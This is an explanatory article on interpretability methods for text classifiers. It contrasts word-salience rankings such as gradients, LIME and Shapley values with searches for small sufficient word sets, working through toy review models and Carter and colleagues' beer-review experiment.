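# Explaining a text model's prediction: searching for a small set of words versus ranking words by salience

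## Two ways to explain a prediction with a few words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a reader can't tell from the millions of numbers inside one why a review got its label. One common remedy is a highlight explanation, which picks out the words in the input that mattered most to one prediction. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats it as one of three common forms of explanation, along with free-text justifications and step-by-step reasoning.

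Highlights can reveal that a model is right for bad reasons, which held-out accuracy can miss. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

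One way to make such a list is to give every word a salience score, a number for how much it matters to the prediction, and show the words with the highest scores. The other is to search directly for a sufficient subset, a set of words that keeps the prediction unchanged, or the model's confidence above some threshold, when all other words are removed.

A toy model from *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) can illustrate both kinds of explanation and is simple enough to check by hand. The model looks for three phrases in order and returns the score of the first one it finds in a review: 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice" and 0.6 for "good". If it finds none of them, it returns 0. The paper uses the score as a measure of sentiment strength, but here it stands for the model's confidence in the label "positive". For the review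 "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the model returns 0.7.

| | The | movie | was | good | it | was | actually | nice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience score (Shapley value) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Subset explanation | | | | | | | | kept |

Salience scores are usually shown as a heatmap, with shades of colour in place of the numbers in the upper row. "Good" has a positive score because the model would return 0.6 based on that word if "nice" were missing. The subset leaves out "good" because "nice" alone is enough for 0.7. Camburu and colleagues argue that both explanations describe the model correctly. The scores measure how much each word matters on average across many partial versions of the review, while the subset shows which words are enough in this one. A reader could not tell from the scores alone whether the model needs both words or only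 one of them.

### Where the scores come from

Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The simplest salience method computes the gradient, which is how fast the model's output changes when those numbers change slightly. A token's score is the size of its gradient. This method takes little compute, but it can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0.

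Their own method, Integrated Gradients, gets round the flat stretch. It starts from a baseline input x′ that carries no information, such as all-zero embeddings, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum exactly to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calls.

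Leave-one-out scoring, also known as occlusion, needs no gradients. It removes one token, runs the model again and takes the drop in confidence as that token's score. Each run of the model on one input is a forward pass, the usual unit for measuring an explanation's computation, so a review of n tokens needs n + 1 passes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored the words of film-review sentences by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, and found that some scores were negative. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence, "bonehead" scored −0.82 because the model was more confident in the correct label without it.

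Leave-one-out works poorly when words are redundant. In the toy review, removing "nice" lowers the score by only 0.1, and removing "good" does not lower it at all. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". Deleting any one adjective leaves two others that support the same prediction, so all three can look unimportant.

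LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the input, each with a random set of words removed. It runs the model on each copy and fits a linear model with one weight per word to the model's outputs, giving more importance to copies close to the original. The weights are the words' scores. To keep the explanation readable, LIME allows at most K words to have non-zero weight.

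Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Add the words to an empty input one at a time, note how much each raises the output when it arrives, and average over every possible order. In half of all orders "nice" arrives before "good" and lifts the toy model's output from 0 to 0.7; in the other half it lifts it from 0.6 to 0.7. The average is 0.4. "Good" adds either 0.6 or nothing, which gives the 0.3 in the table. Written over subsets S of the other words, with n words in all, the same average is:

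score of word i = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

A 20-word review has more than a million subsets of words, so the exact sum soon becomes impractical to compute as texts get longer. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the SHAP family of methods, which approximate these values. One of them fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights the samples differently.

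Each method defines importance differently, so they can disagree without any of them containing a mistake. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one over the other "somewhat subjective". Disagreement on real text can be just as wide. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to the same sentence and the same classifier, which was built on BERT, a language model from Google. The token "eastwood" got the highest score from the gradient method, the lowest from LIME and a middling one from Integrated Gradients.

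They also ran a test in which they knew which tokens the model relied on, because they had planted artificial tokens in the training data that determined the label. On BERT, a gradient score ranked the planted tokens highest at least 99% of the time in seven of nine settings. On an LSTM, an older kind of network, the same score was right only about half the time in six of the nine. A scoring method that works on one model may therefore not work on another. Sun records that researchers have since adapted these families of methods to decoder-only language models, which write text one token at a time.

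### Judging scores and sets by the same test

Formally, a subset explanation is a binary vector with one entry per token, 1 for "keep" and 0 for "remove". The toy explanation is 00000001. Giving a 1 to the k tokens with the highest scores and a 0 to the rest turns a ranking into the same kind of vector, so this top-k explanation is also a subset. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) use this conversion to compare scoring methods with search methods at the same sparsity level, meaning the share of the input's tokens that an explanation may contain.

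The standard pair of tests comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let f be the model's confidence in the label that it predicted on the full input. Then:

Sufficiency = f(full input) − f(explanation's tokens alone)

Comprehensiveness = f(full input) − f(input without the explanation's tokens)

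A lower Sufficiency score is better, because it means the model loses little confidence when only the chosen words remain. A higher Comprehensiveness score is better, because removing the words that mattered should lower the model's confidence. For the toy review, the explanation {nice} has a Sufficiency score of 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 but a Comprehensiveness score of only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, because "good" is still there. An explanation can therefore do very well on one test and badly on the other. The explanation {good, nice} does well on both, with a Sufficiency score of 0 and a Comprehensiveness score of 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. Either score can fall below zero when the model is more confident on the reduced text than on the original.

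Both scores depend on how many tokens the explanation may keep, so DeYoung and colleagues average them over several cutoffs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. On film reviews, with a BERT-based classifier, LIME's rankings got an average Sufficiency of 0.093 and Comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.330 and 0.058 for random rankings.

These tests are meant to measure faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast of reoffending with a convincing explanation and assumes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning. If it is unfaithful, the judge is misled because it is plausible. Human judgement cannot determine whether an explanation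 is faithful, since anyone who could tell whether the highlighted words drove the prediction would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

An explanation can also be useful without reflecting the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they could tell from the highlights whether the model was right.

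In the ERASER results, ranking words by attention did better than LIME on one of the two properties and worse on the other. Attention is the set of internal weights with which a network combines information from different tokens. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that the attention rankings agreed with the human-marked evidence better than LIME's did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their Comprehensiveness was worse (0.129 against 0.187).

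Sun reports that Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness are still the common tests of faithfulness for highlights in 2026, but notes that they have limits. Removing words can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, or take away context that the remaining words need. Each test also checks only one kind of dependence between words and prediction. A bad score is a reason to doubt that a highlight is faithful, but I would not treat a good score as proof.

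### Why explanations are short, and what that costs

Without a limit on length, the Sufficiency test is trivial, because the full input always scores exactly 0 but explains nothing. Explanations also need to be short enough for people to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users can't be expected to understand it from the features' weights, even if they can see every weight.

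"As short as possible" can mean two things. A sufficient subset is subset-minimal if dropping any token makes it insufficient. It is a smallest sufficient subset if no other sufficient subset of the input has fewer tokens. The two differ for the toy model on a second review, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", if a set must contribute at least 0.65 to be sufficient. The pair {very, good} contributes 0.9, and neither word can be dropped, because "good" alone contributes 0.6 and "very" alone contributes 0. The pair is therefore subset-minimal, but it is not a smallest sufficient subset, because {nice} contributes 0.7.

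The difference matters because the weaker property is much easier to establish. Checking that no single token can be dropped takes one forward pass per token in the set. Showing that a four-word set is the smallest requires ruling out every set of three words or fewer, and a 200-word review has 1,313,400 sets of exactly three. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for a set with as few features as possible, but they prove only that no single feature can be removed from the set their procedure returns. This is weaker than the condition Camburu and colleagues use, that no smaller set inside the explanation gives the same prediction, because in a neural network removing a second word can restore confidence lost by removing the first.

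A short list also leaves out information, whether it comes from a search or a ranking. Another toy model from Camburu and colleagues adds up its scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste, and caps the total at 1. On "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" it returns 1, and the minimal sufficient subset is {amazing, appearance}. The good smell and the bad taste cancel out, so the subset includes neither, although the model used both. The full list of Shapley values does include them, with 0.40 for "good" and −0.23 for "bad". Shortening that list to its highest scores removes the evidence against the prediction first.

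Keeping only the top k words also discards the sizes of their scores. Five highlighted words look the same whether one has nearly all the credit or all five share it equally. Because each word got its score separately, the only way to find out whether the k words are enough for the prediction is to run the model on them together.

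## Why the top-ranked words may not be the best small set

When only four words in a review matter, we can easily run the model on every subset of them and compare the best subsets with the top-ranked words. Suppose a film review reads "a great cast, a superb score and not a bad scene in it", and the model ignores everything except "great", "superb", "not" and "bad". The table gives the model's probability of "positive" for each of the sixteen subsets of these four words when the other words are removed. The best set of each size is listed first. The numbers are invented.

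| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| One | great 0.80; superb 0.78; not 0.45; bad 0.10 |
| Two | not + bad 0.90; great + superb 0.82; great + not 0.79; superb + not 0.77; great + bad 0.40; superb + bad 0.38 |
| Three | great + not + bad 0.94; superb + not + bad 0.93; great + superb + not 0.81; great + superb + bad 0.45 |
| All four | 0.95 |

The best single word is "great", but the best pair is "not" and "bad". No ranking can give both answers, whatever scoring method produces it. "Great" must come first for the top word to be right, but then the top two words include "great" and so can't be "not" and "bad".

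### Three rankings of the same words

Write v(S) for the model's probability when the input keeps only the words in S. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many explanation methods into one notation, lists these among the ways to turn v into an explanation:

score of word i on its own = v({i}) − v(no words)

best set of size k = the S with the highest v(S) among all sets of k words

On its own, "great" raises the probability by 0.30 and "superb" raises it by 0.28, while "not" lowers it by 0.05 and "bad" lowers it by 0.40. Leave-one-out scores, which measure how far the probability falls from the full review's 0.95 when a word is removed, rank the words in almost the reverse order: 0.50 for "not", 0.14 for "bad", 0.02 for "great" and 0.01 for "superb".

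Shapley values cover both of these situations and everything between them. The value for "not" is a weighted average of how much the word adds to each of the eight sets that lack it. With four words, the weight is 1/4 for the empty set and for the set of all three other words, and 1/12 for each of the other six sets.

| Words already present | What "not" adds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 | 1/4 |
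| great | 0.79 − 0.80 = −0.01 | 1/12 |
| superb | 0.77 − 0.78 = −0.01 | 1/12 |
| bad | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 1/12 |
| great, superb | 0.81 − 0.82 = −0.01 | 1/12 |
| great, bad | 0.94 − 0.40 = 0.54 | 1/12 |
| superb, bad | 0.93 − 0.38 = 0.55 | 1/12 |
| great, superb, bad | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 | 1/4 |

The weighted sum is −0.0125 + 0.065 + 0.09 + 0.125 = 0.2675, or about 0.268. The same calculation gives 0.149 for "great", 0.133 for "superb" and −0.099 for "bad". The four values add up to 0.45, which is 0.95 for the full review minus 0.50 for no words.

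Here is what the model returns when it sees only the top words of each ranking:

| Ranking | Order | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word on its own | great, superb, not, bad | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Leave-one-out | not, bad, great, superb | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Shapley value | not, great, superb, bad | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Best set of each size | (no single order) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

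Scoring each word on its own finds the best single word, but its top two words score 0.82, while the best pair scores 0.90. Leave-one-out finds the best pair and the best three, but when given only its top word, "not", the model slightly favours "negative". The Shapley ranking misses the best set at all three sizes. Sorting by absolute value, so that strong negative scores also rank high, doesn't change the order.

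The Shapley values are correct, but they average over partial reviews and give substantial weight to ones without "not", a word the full review contains. "Not" scores highest because it adds a great deal when "bad" is present, though it adds almost nothing otherwise. "Bad" has a negative value because sets that contain "not" contribute 0.098 to it and sets without "not" contribute −0.198.

The same thing happens with the second toy review from Camburu and colleagues, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good". Its Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". The top two words, "good" and "nice", give a score of 0.7, but "very" and "good" give the full 0.9.

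### Redundancy, interaction and nesting

"Great" and "superb" are redundant. Separately they add 0.30 and 0.28, but together they add only 0.32. Redundancy can mislead a ranking in two ways. Scoring each word on its own puts both near the top, so a two-word explanation includes both even though the second adds only 0.02. Leave-one-out puts both near the bottom, because removing either word has little effect while the other remains.

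Adding synonyms to a real classifier's input gives a similar pattern. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) reports that DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, called "a bad movie" negative with a confidence of 0.9981. Adding "terrible" raised this to 0.9983, and adding "awful" raised it to 0.9984. Adding "horrible" as well did not change it. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a probability that close to 1 has almost no room to rise.

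Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, study which features are needed to predict an outcome across a whole dataset. In one example, three features form a chain in which the first influences the second, the second influences the third, and only the third affects the outcome directly. The first two therefore add nothing once the third is known. The Shapley values are still 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, because the first two are informative whenever the third is missing. Zheng and Raskutti conclude that averaging a feature's contributions across contexts measures how much it contributes but doesn't show whether it is redundant. They propose taking the minimum instead.

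"Not" and "bad" interact, meaning their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Adding their separate effects of −0.05 and −0.40 to the starting point of 0.50 would give 0.05, but the model returns 0.90 when both are present. Any method that tests each word without the other will count both as evidence against the prediction.

Real classifiers learn negation this way. In *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020), LIME gave negative scores to most of the single words in a film review that a BERT classifier had classified as positive. BII, which scores pairs of words as well as single words, found a strong positive interaction between "not" and "bad". In another review, it gave almost no importance to any single word but a large positive score to the pair "couldn't" and "stop". *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) looked for negation more systematically in an LSTM. It collected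 short phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting", and subtracted the scores of the negating word and of the words it negates from the score of the whole phrase. The remainders clearly differed between positive and negative phrases, and they were among the largest interactions the method found.

When features interact, sets of features with equal scores can produce different outputs. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the function X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where each feature is independent with an average of 0 and has the value 1 in the input. The output is 3, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 1. If the removed features are replaced with their average of 0, keeping X₂ and X₃ gives an output of 2, while keeping any other pair gives 1. Because the three scores are equal, ranking by them can't identify the better pair.

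A word that no minimal explanation needs can even score higher than a word that every minimal explanation needs. In the four-word review, suppose a set counts as sufficient if it gives at least 0.90. Every sufficient set then contains both "not" and "bad", and that pair is the only subset-minimal one. Yet "great" and "superb" both have higher Shapley values than "bad". *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) treats such reversals as a serious objection to using Shapley values as the theoretical basis for explanations. That seems too strong if the aim is to measure average influence, but the objection is fair when the top-ranked words are read as a sufficient set.

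One possible fix is to score groups of words too, but a 300-word review has 44,850 pairs alone. *SPEX* (2025) reports that earlier methods for scoring interactions work only on short inputs, and introduces one that can handle longer inputs. Even with good scores for every pair, finding the set of words with the best combined score still requires a search.

Ranking words always produces nested sets, since the top three words include the top two, and the top two include the top one. The best set of a given size need not contain the best smaller set. Toussaint (1971), in *Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition*, gave an example in which the best subset of features does not contain the best single feature, even though the features are independent of one another within each class.

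Each set of top-ranked words contains all the smaller ones, so even the best ranking compromises between lengths. Zhou and Shah judge a ranking by its average result over every length, from no words to the full text. Of the 24 possible rankings of the four words, "great", "not", "bad", "superb" has the best average Sufficiency. It gives the best set at one word and at three, but its top two words have a Sufficiency of only 0.79. Hase and colleagues' objective allows a separate set at each sparsity level, so the explanation can be "great" at one word and "not bad" at two.

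Some searches also produce nested sets. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, point out that adding or removing features one at a time gives nested subsets if the procedure never revisits a decision. Such a search still has an advantage over scoring each word separately, because it tests each word together with the words it has kept so far.

### How many sets a ranking leaves untried

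A ranking gives only one set of words at each length, but there are 15,504 ways to choose 5 words from a 20-word review and about 7.7 × 10²⁴ ways to choose 15 from a 300-word one. At a thousand forward passes a second, trying every set would take about 16 seconds for the short review and about 240 trillion years for the long one.

Computing exact Shapley values takes far more model evaluations than finding the best five words by brute force, because it requires the model's output for subsets of every size. In the four-word example, those same outputs also show which set of each size is best. In practice, people approximate both the Shapley values and the best set.

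A search that skips some sets isn't guaranteed to find the best one. Peña and Nilsson prove a result of this kind for choosing the features of a dataset in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*. They measure a set of features by the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with it, so adding a feature can never make a set worse. Apart from that constraint, the sets can come in any order from best to worst. A method that leaves even one set of size k untested may therefore miss the best one, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. A neural network's confidence in one prediction doesn't obey even that constraint. In the example, adding "bad" to "great" lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.40. The existence of a better set is therefore a reason to search, but a practical search isn't guaranteed to find that set or even to beat the ranking.

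The choice of set usually matters most when the explanation has to be short, because short sets can differ more from each other. In a 300-word text, two sets of 15 words may have none in common, while any two sets of 285 share at least 270. If the explanation can include the whole text, every method returns the same set. The number of possible sets has little to do with this, since there are exactly as many ways to choose 285 words out of 300 as to choose 15.

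Redundant words also do less harm in a longer list. A list of 150 words can include "great", "superb" and a dozen other words of praise and still have room for both "not" and "bad". In a list of 15, which is 5% of the text and the strictest level that Hase and colleagues test, each redundant word may displace one that the prediction depends on. However, the loss need not shrink steadily as the list grows. The Shapley ranking puts "bad" last, so its top three words still fall 0.13 short of the best three, and the gap closes only when the list includes the whole review.

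### When a ranking is enough

For some models, the top k words really are the best set of size k. Carter and colleagues describe the case where the output is an increasing function of a weighted sum:

f(x) = g(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ)

Here g is an increasing function, xᵢ is the value of feature i, and βᵢ is its weight. Carter and colleagues scale each feature so that its average is zero and replace a removed feature with that average, so removing feature i subtracts exactly βᵢxᵢ from the sum. Logistic regression on word counts is a common model of this type.

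If a set of k features leaves out a feature with a larger contribution βᵢxᵢ than one it includes, swapping the two raises the sum and, because g is increasing, the output. Repeating such swaps leads to the k features with the largest contributions, so no other set of that size gives a higher output. The best sets are also nested, since going from k to k + 1 only adds the feature with the next-largest contribution.

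In such a model, all three methods rank the features in the same order, because a feature with a larger contribution raises the output more on its own, lowers it more when removed from the full input, and adds more in any comparable context between the two. This allows a quick check. If the solo and leave-one-out rankings of a text's words disagree by more than ties and rounding can explain, as they do in the four-word review, the model does not have this simple form on that input. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the model has this form, because an interaction may appear only in sets that neither method tests.

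An additive model, which adds up a separate term for each feature, also makes it easier to find a smallest sufficient subset. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that for such networks, the number of checks needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. But they prove that even interactions among a small, fixed number of features can make the problem intractable in the worst case.

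Most text classifiers are not additive, but they may be nearly additive on many individual reviews. If a review says "dull" and "overlong" and contains no negation, the two words may contribute separately to the prediction, and a ranking would then lose little or nothing. The loss on real text has to be measured, and Hase and colleagues found gaps of up to 5.4 percentage points in Sufficiency between their best search and the next-best method.

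### What scores tell a reader that a set does not

*Explaining by Removing* argues that Shapley values are the most complete of the summaries it compares, because they divide the whole change in the output among the features while accounting for how the features combine. A selected set is coarse and depends on a size or threshold that the user has to choose. In the four-word review, the pair "not" and "bad" does not show that "great" alone brings the model's output to 0.80, or that "bad" alone lowers it to 0.10. The Shapley values show that "great" and "superb" usually help and that "bad" usually hurts. Someone who wants to predict the model's response to an edited review may find these values more useful than the best pair.

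Reporting only the best set also hides near-ties between words. The best three words in the example are "great", "not" and "bad", which score 0.94, but replacing "great" with "superb" would lower the score by only 0.01. A reader who sees only the winning set may conclude that "superb" doesn't matter. *Explaining by Removing* warns that when features are correlated, a selection method may keep one and drop the rest. The Shapley values of "great" and "superb", 0.149 and 0.133, show that the two words are nearly equal.

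Camburu and colleagues describe a toy model of beer reviews that rates the taste in "Tastes good, refreshing" at 0.6. "Tastes" with either "good" or "refreshing" is enough for that score, so a method that returns a single minimal set includes only one of the two adjectives. Shapley values treat the adjectives equally, assigning 0.1 to each and 0.4 to "Tastes". Camburu and colleagues suggest that showing a set and a list of scores together may explain a prediction better than either alone.

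Averaging also makes scores more stable. Zheng and Raskutti say it makes Shapley values stable and robust, particularly when features are correlated, although they replace the average for their own purpose. A single list of scores can also be used to choose any number of words. A reader who asks for five words and then ten sees the first five again, whereas separate searches for five and ten words may return sets with few words in common.

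Guyon and Elisseeff defend ranking on similar grounds when the task is to choose inputs for training a model. Computing n scores and sorting them is fast, and a ranking is less likely than a search over subsets to fit accidents of the data. A search can have a similar problem when explaining a single prediction. If it tries thousands of word sets and keeps the one with the highest confidence, it has thousands of chances to find a set to which the model gives high confidence for no good reason.

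## Sufficient input subsets: removing words one at a time from beer reviews

A simple way to search for a small sufficient set is to start with the whole text and remove words until only the essential ones are left. Carter and colleagues do this one word at a time, always removing the word whose loss lowers the model's output the least. They call the resulting sets sufficient input subsets. The search uses only the model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model.

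The user first chooses a threshold τ, and the method explains only predictions whose output is at least τ. A text may contain several separate pieces of evidence for the same prediction, so the method looks for a collection of sets S₁, …, S_K with no words in common. If v(S) is again the model's output when the input keeps only the words in S, the collection should meet three criteria:

- **Sufficiency:** v(Sₖ) ≥ τ for every set in the collection.
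- **Minimality:** no smaller set inside any Sₖ reaches τ.
- **Completeness:** v(R) < τ, where R is all the words outside the collection.

An exact search is impractical, so the method meets these criteria only approximately.

### The procedure, step by step

The method has three routines:

1. BackSelect starts with all the words. It tries masking each one in turn, and removes the word whose loss leaves the output highest. It repeats this until no words are left, and puts each removed word on top of a stack.
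2. FindSIS starts with an empty set and adds words from the top of the stack, so the last word removed is the first to return. It stops as soon as the output reaches τ.
3. SIScollection masks the set that FindSIS returned. If the remaining words still reach τ, it runs the first two routines again on those words. Otherwise it stops.

On the four-word review from the previous section, BackSelect goes as follows:

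| Words left | Output if the next word removed is … | Word removed |
|---|---|---|
| great, superb, not, bad | great 0.93; superb 0.94; not 0.45; bad 0.81 | superb |
| great, not, bad | great 0.90; not 0.40; bad 0.79 | great |
| not, bad | not 0.10; bad 0.45 | bad |
| not | not 0.50 | not |

With a threshold of 0.85, FindSIS first adds "not", which gives 0.45, and then "bad", which gives 0.90. It returns {not, bad}. The other two words, "great" and "superb", reach only 0.82 together, so the collection has one set.

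A forward search, which starts from nothing and keeps adding the word that helps most, would give a much longer explanation here. It would choose "great" (0.80), then "superb" (0.82), then "not" (0.81), and would reach 0.85 only with all four words. Carter and colleagues prefer backward removal because it tests each word alongside all the words still left, so it can account for interactions that a forward search misses.

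BackSelect needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 forward passes for four words, and p(p + 1)/2 for p words. A 200-word review takes 20,100 passes, compared with 201 for leave-one-out scores. Finding k sets takes on the order of p²k passes. The passes within one step don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can run them as a batch. Batching reduces the number of successive steps to the order of pk, but the total computation stays the same.

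The procedure keeps removing words after the output has fallen below τ because the output can recover if the next word removed was pulling it down. Carter and colleagues show this with a handwritten 9 and a threshold of 0.7. Stopping at the first drop below the threshold would have left a set of pixels on which the classifier gave the digit a probability of 0.700. The complete sweep found a smaller set with a probability of 0.704.

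### What the procedure guarantees

Carter and colleagues prove two propositions about the sets. By Proposition 1, the returned set is the smallest sufficient one that BackSelect evaluated in that round, and removing any single word would make it insufficient. The single-word claim holds because BackSelect, after reaching the returned set, tried removing each of its words and kept the best result. FindSIS works upwards from the smallest sets, so it would have stopped at that result if it had reached τ.

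However, BackSelect may miss smaller sufficient sets. If the threshold for the four-word review is 0.75 instead of 0.85, the first set it finds is still {not, bad}. This set is subset-minimal, since "not" alone gives 0.45 and "bad" alone gives 0.10, but "great" alone gives 0.80 and is a smaller sufficient set. BackSelect never tested "great" alone in that round because it removed the word while "not" and "bad" were both still present. A forward search would have found it at the first step.

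The minimality criterion can fail too. Suppose words A, B and C give 0.90 together, B and C give 0.65, and the other two pairs give 0.60, while A alone gives 0.90 and B or C alone gives 0.30. BackSelect removes A first and never tests it alone. With a threshold of 0.85, FindSIS then returns all three words, although A would have been enough.

Proposition 2 concerns completeness. If any words remain after the method has masked the whole collection, the model's output on those words together is below τ. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that no sufficient subset remains outside the collection. That would follow if adding words never lowered the output, but adding "bad" to "great" does. If only those two words were left and the threshold were 0.75, the method would stop because their joint output is 0.40, and it would miss the sufficient subset {great}.

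The method also gives no explanation when a fully masked input already reaches τ. In the four-word review, this happens at a threshold of 0.50, because the model outputs 0.50 when every word is masked. Carter and colleagues regard such a prediction as a default that no particular part of the text can account for. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that, in general, whether sufficient explanations exist depends on the combination of the classifier and the rule for which parts of an input an explanation may select.

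### Several explanations for one prediction

At the 0.75 threshold, the method continues after finding {not, bad} because the remaining words, "great" and "superb", still score 0.82 together. It searches again and returns {great}. That leaves only "superb", which scores 0.78 and becomes the third set.

Carter and colleagues describe two idealised models that help interpret such a collection. Both detect several separate patterns. If the model outputs the score of the strongest pattern, the method returns a separate set for each pattern that is sufficient by itself. If it outputs the score of the weakest, it needs all the patterns, and the method returns a single set containing them all. Several sets therefore suggest alternatives, while one longer set suggests evidence that the model needs in combination.

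If there is room for only one set, choosing the shortest can mislead. "Great" is sufficient by itself, but removing it from the full review lowers the model's output by only 0.02, while removing "not" and "bad" together lowers it by 0.13. By this measure, called Comprehensiveness, {not, bad} is the better single explanation, even though it is longer.

Requiring the sets to have no words in common keeps the collection small, but it also leaves out some sufficient sets. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that for the toy review "Tastes good, refreshing", the method returns only one of the two sufficient pairs because both contain "Tastes". The requirement may exclude many sets in practice, at least for images. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) found about two minimal sufficient sets per image when the sets could not overlap, and about five when two sets could share one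 patch.

A collection may also include sets that played no part in the prediction. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* describes a review that contains "amazing" twice. Either occurrence is sufficient alone, but the toy model used only the first to make its decision. Masking the rest of the text can't distinguish the two occurrences, because it shows what the model would predict from a word alone, not whether the model used that word in the original review.

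There is some evidence that people benefit from seeing more than one sufficient set. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a study in which users predicted how a classifier would respond to partly covered images. Their average accuracy was 57% without explanations and 86% with a display that showed several sufficient sets for each image and what happened when one or two patches were missing from them. Ordinary heatmaps made no significant difference. The gain may be smaller for other images and tasks, because all the images in the study had more than one explanation and the display included information very close to what users had to predict.

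### The beer-review experiment

Carter and colleagues tested the method on reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users rate a beer's aroma, appearance and palate separately. For each aspect, they trained an LSTM to predict the rating from the text alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained the aroma model on 70,000 reviews, and its predictions on test reviews had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual ratings. They set the threshold for a strongly positive aroma at a predicted rating of 0.85.

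To mask a word, they replaced its embedding with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. They checked this choice by masking one random word at a time, 10,000 times. The prediction changed by −0.0007 on average, about the same as when they substituted another random word. Deleting the word, or replacing it with zeros or a padding token, changed the prediction more. This reasonably supports masking one word, but the explanations typically mask more than 95% of a review, which the check does not cover.

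They compared the search with rankings from Integrated Gradients, LIME, and single-word perturbation, a form of leave-one-out scoring that masks each word instead of deleting it. Comparing a short set of words with a long one would show little, so they made the comparison in two ways. They first took as many top-ranked words from each ranking as the search had used. The model's prediction from those words alone was often well below the 0.85 threshold.

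Then they let each ranking add words in order until it reached the threshold, using FindSIS just as the search does. The rankings now needed more words, as these shares of the review's text show:

| Method | Aroma, median | Aroma, longest | Appearance, median | Palate, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward search | 3.9% | 17.3% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Single-word perturbation | 5.1% | 18.3% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
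| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% | 3.7% | 3.2% |

In a 200-word review, the median lengths for aroma would be about 8 words for the search, 10 for single-word perturbation, 14 for LIME and 15 for Integrated Gradients.

The two largest gaps probably overstate the advantage of searching. For Integrated Gradients, Carter and colleagues summed the absolute values of the scores across each word's embedding, which discards the sign. So a word that counts strongly against a good aroma can rank near the top and enter the set early, making the threshold harder to reach. LIME learned its scores from reviews with words deleted, but the test masked words instead.

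Single-word perturbation is the fairest comparison because it uses the same masking as the search and keeps the sign of each word's effect. Its sets were still longer than the search's. The difference on aroma was statistically significant (p = 0.000001) but amounts to about two words in a 200-word review, and removing those two words takes roughly a hundred times as many forward passes. The search may not find the shorter set for every review. On palate, its longest set covered 13.7% of the text, compared with 11.8% for single-word perturbation.

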